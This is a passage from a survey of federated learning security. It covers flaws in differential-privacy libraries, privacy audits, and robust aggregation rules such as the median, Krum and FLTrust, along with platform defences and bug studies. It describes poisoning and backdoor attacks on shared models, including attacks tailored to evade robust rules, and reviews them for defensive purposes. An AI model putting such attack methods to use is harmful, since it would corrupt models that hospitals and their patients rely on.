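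Rounding can break the guarantee even with good random numbers. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so some results can never occur. A noisy count might land on a particular value if the true count is 11 but not if it is 10. Anyone who sees that value can then rule out a true count of 10, whatever the stated epsilon. Ilya Mironov showed that the textbook method of adding noise has this flaw on ordinary computers, as *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) recounts.

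OpenDP, a widely used open-source library, avoids rounding errors by drawing whole-number noise with exact fractions. In *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler*, Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew a million samples from version 0.14.0 and found that values at regular intervals came up too often. The cause was a mistake in how another library divides fractions. Dividing 2/5 by 2 should give 1/5, for example, but the faulty formula gives 1/4 because it divides 5 by 2 and drops the remainder.

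The researchers found that some results exceeded the promised limit in their test at an epsilon of 0.1, but they did not calculate how much privacy people lost. OpenDP fixed the problem in version 0.14.2, in March 2026. The other library's developers had corrected their code two years earlier but never released the correction.

Cebere and colleagues looked for mistakes in how programs use noise. They ran each program on two datasets that differed in one record, with identical random numbers, and checked for changes that should not occur. They found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. One program cleaned the data but then used the uncleaned version, so a single extreme value could have an unlimited effect. Another used its privacy budget twice but reported only one use. A third could set the noise to zero.

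The researchers found no violations in the parts of OpenDP they tested, and they recommend it. Their faster check would have missed the division error because it assumes that the basic noise generator works, so a platform needs the slower test as well.

Opacus, Meta's library for private training, adds noise and then divides by a number calculated from the size of the dataset, which depends on whether a given person is included. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* how this can reveal whether that person was included. Dividing by 5 instead of 4, for example, makes the noise narrower, and an observer who sees many parameters can measure the difference. The team tested four methods, three of them built on Opacus, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed.

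The tests used datasets that shared only two to five records. Cebere and colleagues found the same dependence on dataset size in Opacus, and regard it as a violation for small datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that it can matter for large datasets too, because the leak grows with the number of parameters. With 10,000 records, adding one more changes the noise by 0.01%, and measuring that change takes a model with roughly 50 million parameters, fewer than many language models have. The observer would also need to know everyone else's contribution exactly, which the definition allows for but few real attackers could manage. Dividing by a fixed number chosen in advance would remove the leak.

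### Audits that measure leakage

An audit tests a privacy guarantee by attacking the trained model. Suppose a platform claims an epsilon of 2 with a negligible delta. The auditor trains the model many times with and without a chosen record, and the attack detects the record in 30% of the runs that include it and in 1% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 30, which is greater than $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the claim is false. The true epsilon must be at least $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$, apart from sampling error.

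According to *KV-Auditor* (2025), CANIFE was the first audit method for private federated learning. It adds a test participant, called a canary, to a training round with an honest server and measures how clearly the canary can be detected in the result.

Audits often find far less leakage than the proof allows. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) suggests that current proofs may overstate the true epsilon. If so, a model with a proven epsilon of 8 may be safer than one whose true epsilon is 8. However, an audit gives only a lower bound on epsilon, because a better attack might find more leakage.

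An audit can also test the wrong program. Wang and colleagues point out that many earlier audits of private training found no violation but left out the final division, where the leak occurs.

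## Poisoned updates and robust aggregation

Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect the people whose records a data holder uses. The shared model also needs protection, because the server cannot see how a data holder produced its update. In a poisoning attack, a data holder tries to damage the model by sending a false update or training on altered data.

### Damage and backdoors

Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse on all kinds of input. A model that outlines tumours, for example, might draw less accurate edges for all patients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time. The operator of a model with 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

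A backdoor makes the model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses, such as scans with a particular mark in one corner. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training records, for example by swapping the labels "tumour" and "no tumour", and the data holder's software trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls that software and changes the update directly. Model poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can send any update, including ones that training could not produce.

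Accidents can also produce misleading updates, for example when a hospital exports blood sugar readings in the wrong unit. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a defence cannot tell such a fault from sabotage. Researchers call both faulty and malicious participants "Byzantine".

### Median, trimmed mean, clipping and Krum

Suppose four honest hospitals return changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a malicious fifth returns 50. The mean of all five is 10.84, about ten times the honest hospitals' average of 1.05. Giving the hospitals different fixed weights would not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one malicious participant, because that participant can send a number large enough to outweigh all the others.

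Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of participants can move the result. One such rule takes the median, or middle value, of each parameter, which here is 1.1. The median would still be 1.1 if the fifth hospital had sent 5,000.

The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With $k = 1$ and the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, it drops 0.9 and 50 and returns (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 3 = 1.1. To be safe, $k$ must be at least the number of malicious participants, so the rule works only if they are a minority.

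Norm clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a set length, as in differential privacy. With a limit of 2, the false update of 50 shrinks to 2 and the average is 1.24. The false update still affects the average, but no more than any other update of the maximum length. A federation that clips whole updates on the server for privacy already has this defence.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. If up to $f$ of $n$ participants may be malicious, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest others:

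$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

With five hospitals and one possible attacker, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and 50 scores about 4,773. The server adopts one of the two lowest-scoring updates, 1.0 or 1.1, and ignores the other four. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

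Krum needs at least $2f + 3$ participants to tolerate $f$ attackers, according to *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), so a federation of four hospitals cannot use it even against a single attacker. It also compares every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten hospitals and about 12.5 million for a round with 5,000 phones.

Krum and the trimmed mean require the operator to guess the number of attackers. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) observe in *FLAegis* that this number is hard to know in practice. If two of the five hospitals send 50 and the operator expected only one attacker, the trimmed mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50 and 50 is 17.4, while the median is still 1.1. FLAegis avoids the guess by grouping similar updates, excluding the smaller group as suspicious and applying a robust rule to the rest.

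### Comparison with a trusted dataset

These rules compare the participants with one another, so they fail if most participants are malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small dataset of its own that is known to be clean. In each round the server trains on this dataset and uses the resulting update, $\Delta_0$, as a reference. It then processes the data holders' updates in three steps:

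1. It measures how closely each update's direction matches the reference, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. This is the update's trust score $T_i$, except that negative values become 0.
2. It rescales each update to the length of the reference.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

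As a formula, the combined update is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert} \, \Delta_i$$

For example, a model might have two parameters and a reference update of (3, 4), which has length 5. Hospital A sends (4, 3), which has the same length and a cosine of 0.96 with the reference, so its score is 0.96. Hospital B sends (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the reference, so it scores 1 and is scaled down to (3, 4). Hospital C sends (−30, −40), which points in the opposite direction, so it scores 0 and has no influence on the result. The average weighted by score is about (3.49, 3.51).

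In tests on handwritten digits, FLTrust used a trusted dataset of fewer than 100 examples and kept the error at 4% even when 60% of the participants were malicious, worked together and knew the defence. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error on the same task from 10% to 90%.

Hospitals would find the method harder to apply than these results suggest. Google could build a trusted dataset for its keyboard by asking employees to type, but the organisation running a coordinating server usually has no patient records of its own. If one hospital supplies the trusted records, that hospital's data determines which updates count as normal. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from any number of attackers, but the proof assumes that all participants' records and the trusted dataset come from the same distribution, and that the error function has a single minimum, which rules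 out most neural networks.

### When the outlier is an honest hospital

Suppose the fifth hospital treats only children and honestly returns 3.0. The mean of the five updates is then 1.44, so the children have some influence on the model. The median is 1.1, the same as when the hospital sent 50. Krum ignores the children's hospital, FLAegis might put it in the smaller, suspicious group, and FLTrust would give it a low score if the trusted dataset contained only adults' data.

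The median in its usual form also ignores the number of records behind each update. In the first section's example, hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records returned changes of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The weighted average was −0.01, but the median is +0.1, so the parameter increases even though the largest hospital's data support a decrease. One security reason for leaving out the weights is that the server cannot check the record counts. Zhang and colleagues note that many researchers use an unweighted mean for the same reason.

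Shejwalkar and colleagues compared how accurately models recognised everyday objects when trained with different aggregation rules, using images distributed unevenly among 1,000 simulated data holders.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum did badly because it selects a single data holder's update, which represents uneven data poorly. The other rules lost little or no accuracy, but these figures are averages over all images. A rule could exclude a group that makes up 1% of patients and lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point. A federation that adopts a robust rule should therefore measure the model's accuracy separately for each hospital and for small groups of patients.

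### How often attackers take part

Early studies of poisoning often assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. For Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. At these levels, every attack they tried reduced accuracy by less than about one percentage point when robust aggregation rules were used.

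Their results for plain averaging are less clear. The introduction says that model poisoning by 0.01% of data holders cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, while the results section describes a loss of about two points. In either case, most of the protection came from random selection. With 34,000 data holders and 50 selected per round, 0.01% amounts to three or four attackers, and only two or three of the 500 rounds would include one. The researchers found that under plain averaging, a single attacker can prevent further learning once the server selects it.

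In March 2026, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 data holders, between 1% and 10% of them malicious. Each round, the server selected 10 holders at random and combined their updates by federated averaging, without any defence. They used six datasets covering images, text and tables. They compared ideal conditions, with similar data and reliable devices, with practical ones, where data were uneven and some devices were slow or lost their connection. They judged each backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of training, because success in the final round alone could be a fluke.

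Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions the results varied widely:

- On Texas 100, the set of hospital records, three of the four attacks had much lower success rates at every share of attackers. The fourth, which targets rare inputs, remained consistently effective.
- On shopping records, one attack worked well at a particular share of attackers but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy at the same time, so an operator would probably have noticed.
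- On everyday photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk. They present the results as graphs without listing the values, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also left out their results on untargeted attacks because they considered them incomplete. The conclusion is less reassuring for hospitals, because an attack kept working on the only medical dataset.

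The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random selection either. The two sets of conditions, as the paper defines them, differ in how even the data are and how reliable the devices are, while the server seems to have selected attackers at random in both. The probabilities can be calculated directly. With 5 malicious data holders among 100, the chance that a round includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{95}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.42$$

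At least one of five attackers would take part in about 210 of 500 rounds. The chance that an attacker takes part in a given round is 10% with one attacker and 67% with ten. Chen and colleagues argue that sustained attacks are unrealistic because the server would select a data holder five times in a row with a probability of only 0.001%. That figure is correct for one particular data holder, but the probability that at least one of five attackers takes part in each of five successive rounds is about 1.2%, more than a thousand times higher.

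### When every hospital takes part

In a hospital federation, every site usually takes part in every round, so random selection doesn't limit how often a malicious hospital contributes. One malicious hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates, the highest share that Chen and colleagues tested. In a federation of five, it supplies a fifth.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such federations because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside a hospital's systems for many rounds, so they did not test it. They did test data poisoning by a small share of the people who contribute records to 50 organisations, and found no effect even with plain averaging.

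This argument is reasonable for deliberate sabotage by a hospital's management, which would have much to lose. It is weaker for an intruder or a disgruntled employee, and a contract does not prevent a mistake with units. The data poisoning result also depends on many honest organisations diluting a few bad records, and a federation of four hospitals would dilute them much less.

### Attacks designed for robust rules

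A robust rule limits the influence of a false update but does not eliminate it, and an attacker has more influence when the honest hospitals' values differ more. If the rule takes the median and the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a fifth participant can move the result anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1. If the honest values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, it can move the result anywhere between 1 and 2.

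Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can exploit this leeway. In a test with ten participants, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* found that Krum selected the one malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack achieved its aim while the model still performed well on its main task. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports that an attack that adapts to the server's behaviour raised attack success rates by an average of 47.07% against nine robust aggregation rules. It attributes this increase to the rules' shared assumption that malicious updates look unusual.

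Coordination gives attackers a further advantage. In September 2026 Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, reported tests in which a single coordinator directed all the malicious participants. One of the defences was MUD-HoG, which looks for suspicious patterns in each participant's past updates. When 10% of participants were malicious, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell as follows:

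| Images | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| Clothing | 83.9% | 68.5% |
| Everyday objects | 69.9% | 10% |

All three tasks have ten categories, so 10% is no better than guessing. The trimmed mean withstood small numbers of attackers better but weakened sharply at 15%, and every defence failed above 30%. In another test on the clothing images with 10% malicious participants, accuracy stayed below 35% with one coordinator but recovered to nearly 75% with three separate coordinators. The gap between 68.5% and 35% under similar conditions suggests that the figures depend heavily on the set-up.

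These attackers had an advantage because they knew which defence the server used. Shaaban and colleagues tested attackers who assumed the wrong defence, with 20% of participants malicious. Accuracy still fell to about 10% under the trimmed mean, but under Krum it recovered to between 60% and 70% after about 20 rounds.

In a federation of ten hospitals, 20% would be two hospitals working together, or one intruder with access to both. That is less likely than a single compromised site, but an attack may not require coordination. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack on robust aggregation rules in which the compromised participants do not communicate.

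### Noisy data in a radiotherapy federation

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning in a small medical federation. Their model turns a brain MRI scan into an artificial CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without giving the patient a real one. Four centres with 79 patients trained the model on Flower for 20 rounds, with all four taking part in each. A fifth centre with 23 patients only tested the trained model.

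The researchers mixed random noise into one centre's scans, at strengths of 10%, 50% and 100%, and compared averaging with the median. The table shows the average error at the fifth centre, in Hounsfield units (the CT density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0). Without poisoning, the error was 107.1 with averaging and 108.6 with the median.

| Centre with noisy scans | Average, 100% | Median, 100% | Average, 50% | Median, 50% | Average, 10% | Median, 10% |
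|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 patients) | 192.3 | 115.2 | 121.6 | 115.5 | 110.9 | 110.6 |
| B (14 patients) | 222.8 | 111.4 | 117.3 | 114.7 | 103.5 | 108.2 |
| C (21 patients) | 623.7 | 124.3 | 180.4 | 119.3 | 119.0 | 108.9 |
| D (29 patients) | 787.0 | 130.6 | 207.0 | 113.6 | 120.5 | 108.5 |

With averaging, pure noise from centre C or D made the model useless. The researchers attribute the greater damage from these two centres to their larger share of the data. Taking the median instead prevented most of the damage, but when D sent pure noise, the error at C was still about 30 units higher than without an attack.

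At 10% noise the median's advantage was inconsistent, and averaging sometimes did better. Part of the reason is that the median can be less accurate than averaging even without an attack. At centre D, for example, its error was then 74.1, compared with 69.4 for averaging. Raggio and colleagues add that weak noise resembles the natural differences between scanners, so a robust rule has little to detect. They warn that small, systematic errors could carry over into the calculation of radiation doses, because routine checks for implausible anatomy may miss a slight shift in density.

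The study used random noise, which resembles the effect of a faulty scanner more than that of a skilled attacker. Its results for the median are therefore good evidence of how the method handles accidental faults, but only a best case for how it would handle deliberate attacks.

Raggio and colleagues also tested two privacy attacks by the server. Reconstruction recovered only rough shapes from the scans, but membership inference, using each centre's separate updates, ranked training scans above other scans 92% to 99% of the time. Secure aggregation reduced this to between 23% and 56%, where 50% is guessing, and barely changed the quality of the artificial CT scans. The test was demanding for the defence because the attacker already had the original scans to compare.

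### Checking updates that the server cannot see

The study recommends both secure aggregation and the median, but it tested them separately. They conflict, because calculating the median requires each centre's value and secure aggregation reveals only the sum. In the example of five hospitals, the server would receive 54.2. It could divide by five to get 10.84, but it could not tell whether one hospital had sent 50 or all five had sent 10.84. The server also cannot clip individual updates, because it cannot see them. Each hospital can clip its own update before masking it, but a malicious hospital can skip that step.

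Detection methods that rely on past behaviour need even more access. Shaaban and colleagues propose that the server store every participant's updates, use them to identify attackers and repair the model without starting again. In their tests, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 9% to 90%. With 15% of participants malicious, the repair took about 0.8 minutes instead of 3.1, roughly 74% less, although the paper's abstract mentions a twentyfold reduction in computation. A hospital federation would have to weigh this benefit against the privacy risk of storing each participant's updates.

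Some systems apply robust rules to updates while keeping them hidden. In one design, the data holders exchange hidden parts of their updates and compare them among themselves, which is a heavy load for each holder. In another, two servers jointly make the comparisons on split updates. Most such systems use distance-based rules like Krum, which need mainly addition and multiplication. The median and the trimmed mean take longer because the servers must compare hidden values for every parameter. The extra time is a problem for a federation of four hospitals, which is too small to use Krum.

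Even calculating the distances between updates is slow when the numbers are hidden. With 32 data holders there are 496 pairs of updates, so a model with a million parameters requires about 496 million multiplications per round, and the servers must exchange messages to carry them out. This work accounts for most of the four hours per round that the earlier two-server scheme needed.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this overhead by condensing the updates before comparing them. Both servers multiply their hidden parts of each update by the same random matrix, which turns millions of parameters into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. The servers can do this without exchanging messages about the updates, and the length of the list depends on the number of data holders, not the size of the model. After choosing which updates to keep, the servers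 add up the full versions.

The shorter lists make the distances slightly inaccurate, so a false update may pass the filter. The servers also clip the remaining updates to limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues report that the design protects almost as well as the original rules and runs much faster. It assumes that fewer than half of the data holders are malicious, and that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

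FLTrust might suit such a system better than Krum because it compares each update only with the server's reference, so it needs 32 comparisons instead of 496. A federation that trusts protected hardware can avoid these calculations and apply any rule, including the median, to readable updates.

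## Which defences the platforms include and how their code is checked

A hospital usually gets its defences from the platform it installs. Researchers have catalogued these defences in detail, and several have compared platforms feature by feature, but they have written much less about whether the platforms' code is sound.

### What the reviews cover

The survey with the most detailed catalogue, by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, covers 217 papers selected from 2,002. It divides defences into security-enhancing ones, which protect the model, and privacy-preserving ones, which protect the records. The first class includes robust aggregation, anomaly detection (flagging unusual updates) and pruning (removing parts of a network that clean data do not activate). The second includes differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation. The survey matches each defence to the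 attacks it can counter and concludes that no security-enhancing defence stops every threat.

Some of the entries need checking against the original papers. The survey lists FLTrust among the privacy defences, but FLTrust defends against poisoning and requires the server to have access to every update. The survey also describes "SoK" as a defence based on multi-party computation, but SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for security review papers.

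Two reviews of federated learning security barely cover flaws in the platforms' own software. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues compare 13 platforms but have no section on such flaws. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a newer review by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), sorts defences by where they act: on the training data, the local updates, the global model or the server. Its stated scope doesn't mention software flaws. The outside attackers it lists intercept messages, infer data or copy the model, but none exploits a bug to break into a server.

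One of the seven rows in Ay and colleagues' table of threats covers the software supply chain, meaning malicious libraries, pretrained models and build tools. They rate protected hardware as a mature defence against it, which seems too high a rating because a malicious library inside an approved program would pass attestation.

The gap probably arises because researchers writing reviews search databases of academic papers for phrases such as "federated learning data poisoning", while software flaws are mostly reported in advisories and vulnerability databases. This gap can mislead someone choosing a platform. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call FedML the most complete of their 13 platforms because it has many defences and can simulate attacks to test them. But FedML also has the unpatched message-loading flaw described earlier, which became public the year after the survey appeared and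 which none of the defences credited to FedML would have prevented.

### Built-in defences on 14 platforms

Chen and colleagues listed the defences included in 14 platforms. The table rearranges their list and marks as "live" the platforms they consider suitable for real deployment.

| Platform | Use | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation | Robust rule |
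|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated (Google) | Simulation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| FLUTE (Microsoft) | Simulation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| FATE (WeBank) | Live | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| IBM FL | Live | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore (Huawei) | Live | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| PySyft (OpenMined) | Live | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| FedLearner (ByteDance) | Live | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
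| FederatedScope (Alibaba) | Both | Yes | – | Yes | – | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL (Baidu) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| FedScale (University of Michigan) | Simulation | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| FedML (University of Southern California) | Both | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| FedLab (UESTC, China) | Simulation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| PFLlib (Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | Simulation | Yes | – | – | – | – |
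| Flower (Flower Labs) | Simulation | Yes | Yes | – | – | Krum, Bulyan |

Of the 14 platforms, 12 list differential privacy, seven list secure aggregation and three list a robust aggregation rule. Only MindSpore lists trusted hardware. All 14 offer plain averaging, and five list no other aggregation method.

A hospital can't use a pure simulator for live work, so the simulator rows matter less to it. Flower is labelled a simulator here but supports live deployment. Without the other five simulators, nine platforms remain, including Flower. Seven of them list differential privacy, six list secure aggregation and three list a robust rule.

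Chen and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of research defences to their complexity, the computing power they require and the extra infrastructure some of them need. This explanation is plausible for encrypted comparisons of updates, but it doesn't explain why so few platforms list even the median, which takes little computation and a few lines of code. The conflict with secure aggregation may be part of the reason, although IBM FL and Flower list both kinds of defence.

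### Where the catalogues disagree

The two catalogues agree on only one of FedML's defences, differential privacy. Chen and colleagues also list secure aggregation and multi-party computation. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list homomorphic encryption and several robust rules instead of these two. They state that no platform they surveyed has a defence based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), but their table lists one for FedML.

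Chen and colleagues also list secure aggregation for FATE and FedScale, but the survey does not. If the survey is right about FATE, FedScale and FedML, only four platforms have secure aggregation, not seven, and the number with a robust rule rises from three to four with the addition of FedML.

Some of this disagreement may come from how reviewers define terms. FATE has homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, either of which can be used to add up updates without the server reading them. One reviewer might call that secure aggregation, while another might reserve the term for masking. FedML's robust rules belong to a component for testing attacks and defences, so Chen and colleagues may not have counted them as protection for live use. The platforms may also have changed between the two publications.

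Soudan and colleagues give a third account, in which Flower, FedML, Substra and OpenFL all get a tick for "cryptographic techniques". Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, however, report that OpenFL has neither secure aggregation nor homomorphic encryption. Both could be right if the tick refers to encrypted connections, which OpenFL has. But the server can still read every update sent over an encrypted connection, so a hospital can't tell from the tick whether its updates would be hidden from the server.

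A hospital therefore needs more detail than these tables give. For secure aggregation, it needs to know which protocol the platform uses, how many colluding participants the protocol tolerates and whether the protocol works with the intended training method.

### Available or switched on

Chen and colleagues leave out NVIDIA FLARE, OpenFL, vantage6 and DataSHIELD, four platforms that matter to hospitals. The next table separates the protections in these platforms' normal design from those that somebody has to choose or configure.

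| Platform | Part of the normal design | Needs a choice or extra set-up |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | Certificates at both ends of each connection | Differential privacy; homomorphic encryption; site rules on researchers' code; protected hardware (preview) |
| OpenFL | Certificates at both ends; code agreed before training | Differential privacy; protected hardware |
| vantage6 | Algorithms run in containers | The hospital's list of permitted algorithms |
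| DataSHIELD | Permitted functions only; minimum group sizes; blocks on known inference attacks since version 6.3.0 | Stricter modes that also block known differencing attacks; differential privacy through an add-on |

Chen and colleagues' table has no columns for most of the protections in vantage6 and DataSHIELD, because those platforms mainly restrict what an analyst can run and see. DataSHIELD's row would be almost empty, although it has more checks on results turned on by default than the other three platforms.

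The defences that researchers study most are hard to enable by default because a platform's developers can't know in advance what privacy budget a federation will accept, how many attackers it should expect or how many independent members it will have. Plain averaging therefore remains the usual default.

Even developers who want these defences can have trouble adding them. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, July 2026) analysed 9,116 issues and proposed code changes from 92 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 495 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Persistent difficulties included adding privacy mechanisms, incompatible software versions, and updates that broke existing programs. The last two also affect security, because a hospital that expects an upgrade to break its analysis has a reason to postpone it, even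 when the upgrade fixes a security flaw.

### Defences in 22 biomedical studies

Chavero-Diez and colleagues reviewed 22 biomedical studies that used federated learning. Seven (32%) reported a privacy technique, but the review lists only six: three studies with differential privacy, two with encryption and one with multi-party computation. It did not count robust aggregation.

Some of the other 15 studies may have used a defence without mentioning it, since medical papers tend to focus on results. Many did not name their platform. Six studies named one according to the review's text, but ten did according to its table. Nine of those ten introduced their own platform in the same paper, and the tenth used NVIDIA FLARE.

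The sample shows that authors seldom report privacy techniques, but it provides almost no evidence of how hospitals configure the established platforms. No study in the sample mentions Flower, OpenFL or vantage6. The review also excluded conference papers and "distributed analyses", a category that probably includes much of the work done with DataSHIELD.

Outsiders can't always check the code behind the published claims. Of the 17 platforms that Chavero-Diez and colleagues compared, two had no public code, two had code that had become unavailable since publication, and one restricted access to its code. FedMedChain was one of the two whose code had become unavailable. The review found any detailed discussion of privacy for only two platforms, FedMedChain and FLARE.

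The review ran an automated quality check on the 12 platforms with enough public information, scoring things like licences, documentation and how easy the software is to find. Chavero-Diez and colleagues regard good scores as a sign of robust software in general. The scores may well predict whether someone will still maintain a platform in five years, but a well-documented program with a clear licence can still load a message from an untrusted sender unsafely. Only Substra and Fed-Biomed documented the other software they depend on, which matters for security because without that list a hospital can't easily tell whether a newly reported flaw in a library affects its platform.

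### What 1,119 bugs showed in 2023

The largest study of bugs in these platforms, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. The researchers collected every closed issue and accepted code change that developers of 17 platforms had labelled as a bug by February 2023. When a change fixed several problems, they counted each one separately, which gave a total of 1,119 bugs.

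Nearly half of the bugs (48.6%) produced a wrong result, and 30.5% crashed the program. The main causes were ordinary programming mistakes:

| Cause | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Faulty or missing logic | 37.4% |
| Wrong or missing assignment of a value | 28.4% |
| Wrong or missing condition | 11.1% |
| Missing or misused function from another component | 8.7% |
| Typing error | 5.5% |

A basic syntax check would have caught most of the typing errors, which suggests that developers sometimes published code without running it. About two thirds of all the bugs were in supporting code, such as utilities and examples, rather than in the core training functions. A security review that covers only the training and aggregation code would miss these bugs, even though researchers often start a project by copying an example.

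Only 11 bugs (1.0%) were security vulnerabilities and seven (0.6%) were privacy leaks. In one of the leaks, FATE failed to encrypt intermediate values before sending them. In another, a missing condition revealed information that FATE should have kept anonymous. Shao and colleagues warn that such leaks are hard to notice and that their count may be too low. Unlike a crash, a missing encryption step doesn't interrupt the user's work, and the program can still produce a correct model.

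The shares depend heavily on one platform. FATE accounts for 733 of the 1,119 bugs and six of the seven privacy leaks, while FedML, which was also popular on GitHub, accounts for only one bug. FATE's code is unlikely to have been 733 times as faulty. Its developers labelled far more of their fixes as bugs, and the study could count only labelled bugs. Developers also often handle security reports privately, so some vulnerabilities may never have appeared in the public lists the study used.

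*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) analyses 3,049 vulnerabilities in deep learning software, drawing on CVE records and on tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Shao and colleagues describe security vulnerabilities as a symptom that sets federated platforms apart from ordinary deep learning software, but this reflects the earlier bug studies they used for comparison. Many federated platforms run on TensorFlow and PyTorch, so a hospital has to keep those libraries up to date as well as the platform itself.

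### Audits before each run

The best-described audit comes from MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained shared models on confidential data to help discover medicines. The data were on a cloud platform, and each company's chemical research was valuable to the other nine. *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, by Dieckmann and Göller, explains how the partners had the software checked before each yearly run. Both worked for Bayer, which managed the auditor for the project.

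The auditor, the German security firm cirosec, had no stake in the platform or the data. It reviewed the architecture, the working procedures and the code, and carried out penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The work covered the servers, the application and the machine learning software. Each audit followed the same timetable:

1. The auditor examined the platform for two weeks and reported its findings in confidence, with a severity rating for each.
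2. The developers spent two weeks on repairs. The drug companies decided which findings needed fixing, because their data were at risk.
3. The auditor spent a week retesting the repairs. The platform could not go into use until they passed.
4. Each company took advice from its own security staff and voted. The run needed at least six votes out of ten.

The timetable was short because developers have to leave the code unchanged during an audit, or the auditor would be testing an outdated version. The partners found five intense weeks more efficient than an audit spread over several months.

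Even so, in each of the first two years the project found faults after the audit and had to change the code before it could continue. Experts from the drug companies reviewed these late changes, and a minimum number had to approve each one. Dieckmann and Göller consider this acceptable if the changes are small and easy to understand. This is a sensible compromise, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. One faulty formula caused the division error that distorted the noise in OpenDP, and one missing check caused the dangerous flaw in FLARE's message format.

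The project ended in 2022. The auditor's findings were confidential, so outsiders can learn from the procedure but not the results. An audit also covers only one version in one installation, so a hospital that installs the same software two years later with different settings can't rely on it.

Much less is public about DataSHIELD. One group paid for a penetration test of Opal, a server program that stores data for DataSHIELD, and a developer promised to fix whatever it found. The test did not cover DataSHIELD itself, and the report belongs to the group that paid. At least one user also runs automatic scanners on the containers for Opal and two related programs, Armadillo and Rock. These scanners compare the software in a container with lists of known flaws, so they can find an outdated library but not a new mistake in a platform's own code. They would not have found the covariance attack,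 which used only permitted functions.

### What a CVE count measures

A flaw gets a CVE only if somebody looks for it, finds it and reports it, and an organisation then assigns an identifier. Roughly,

$$\text{CVEs} = \text{flaws in the code} \times \text{share found} \times \text{share of those given an identifier}$$

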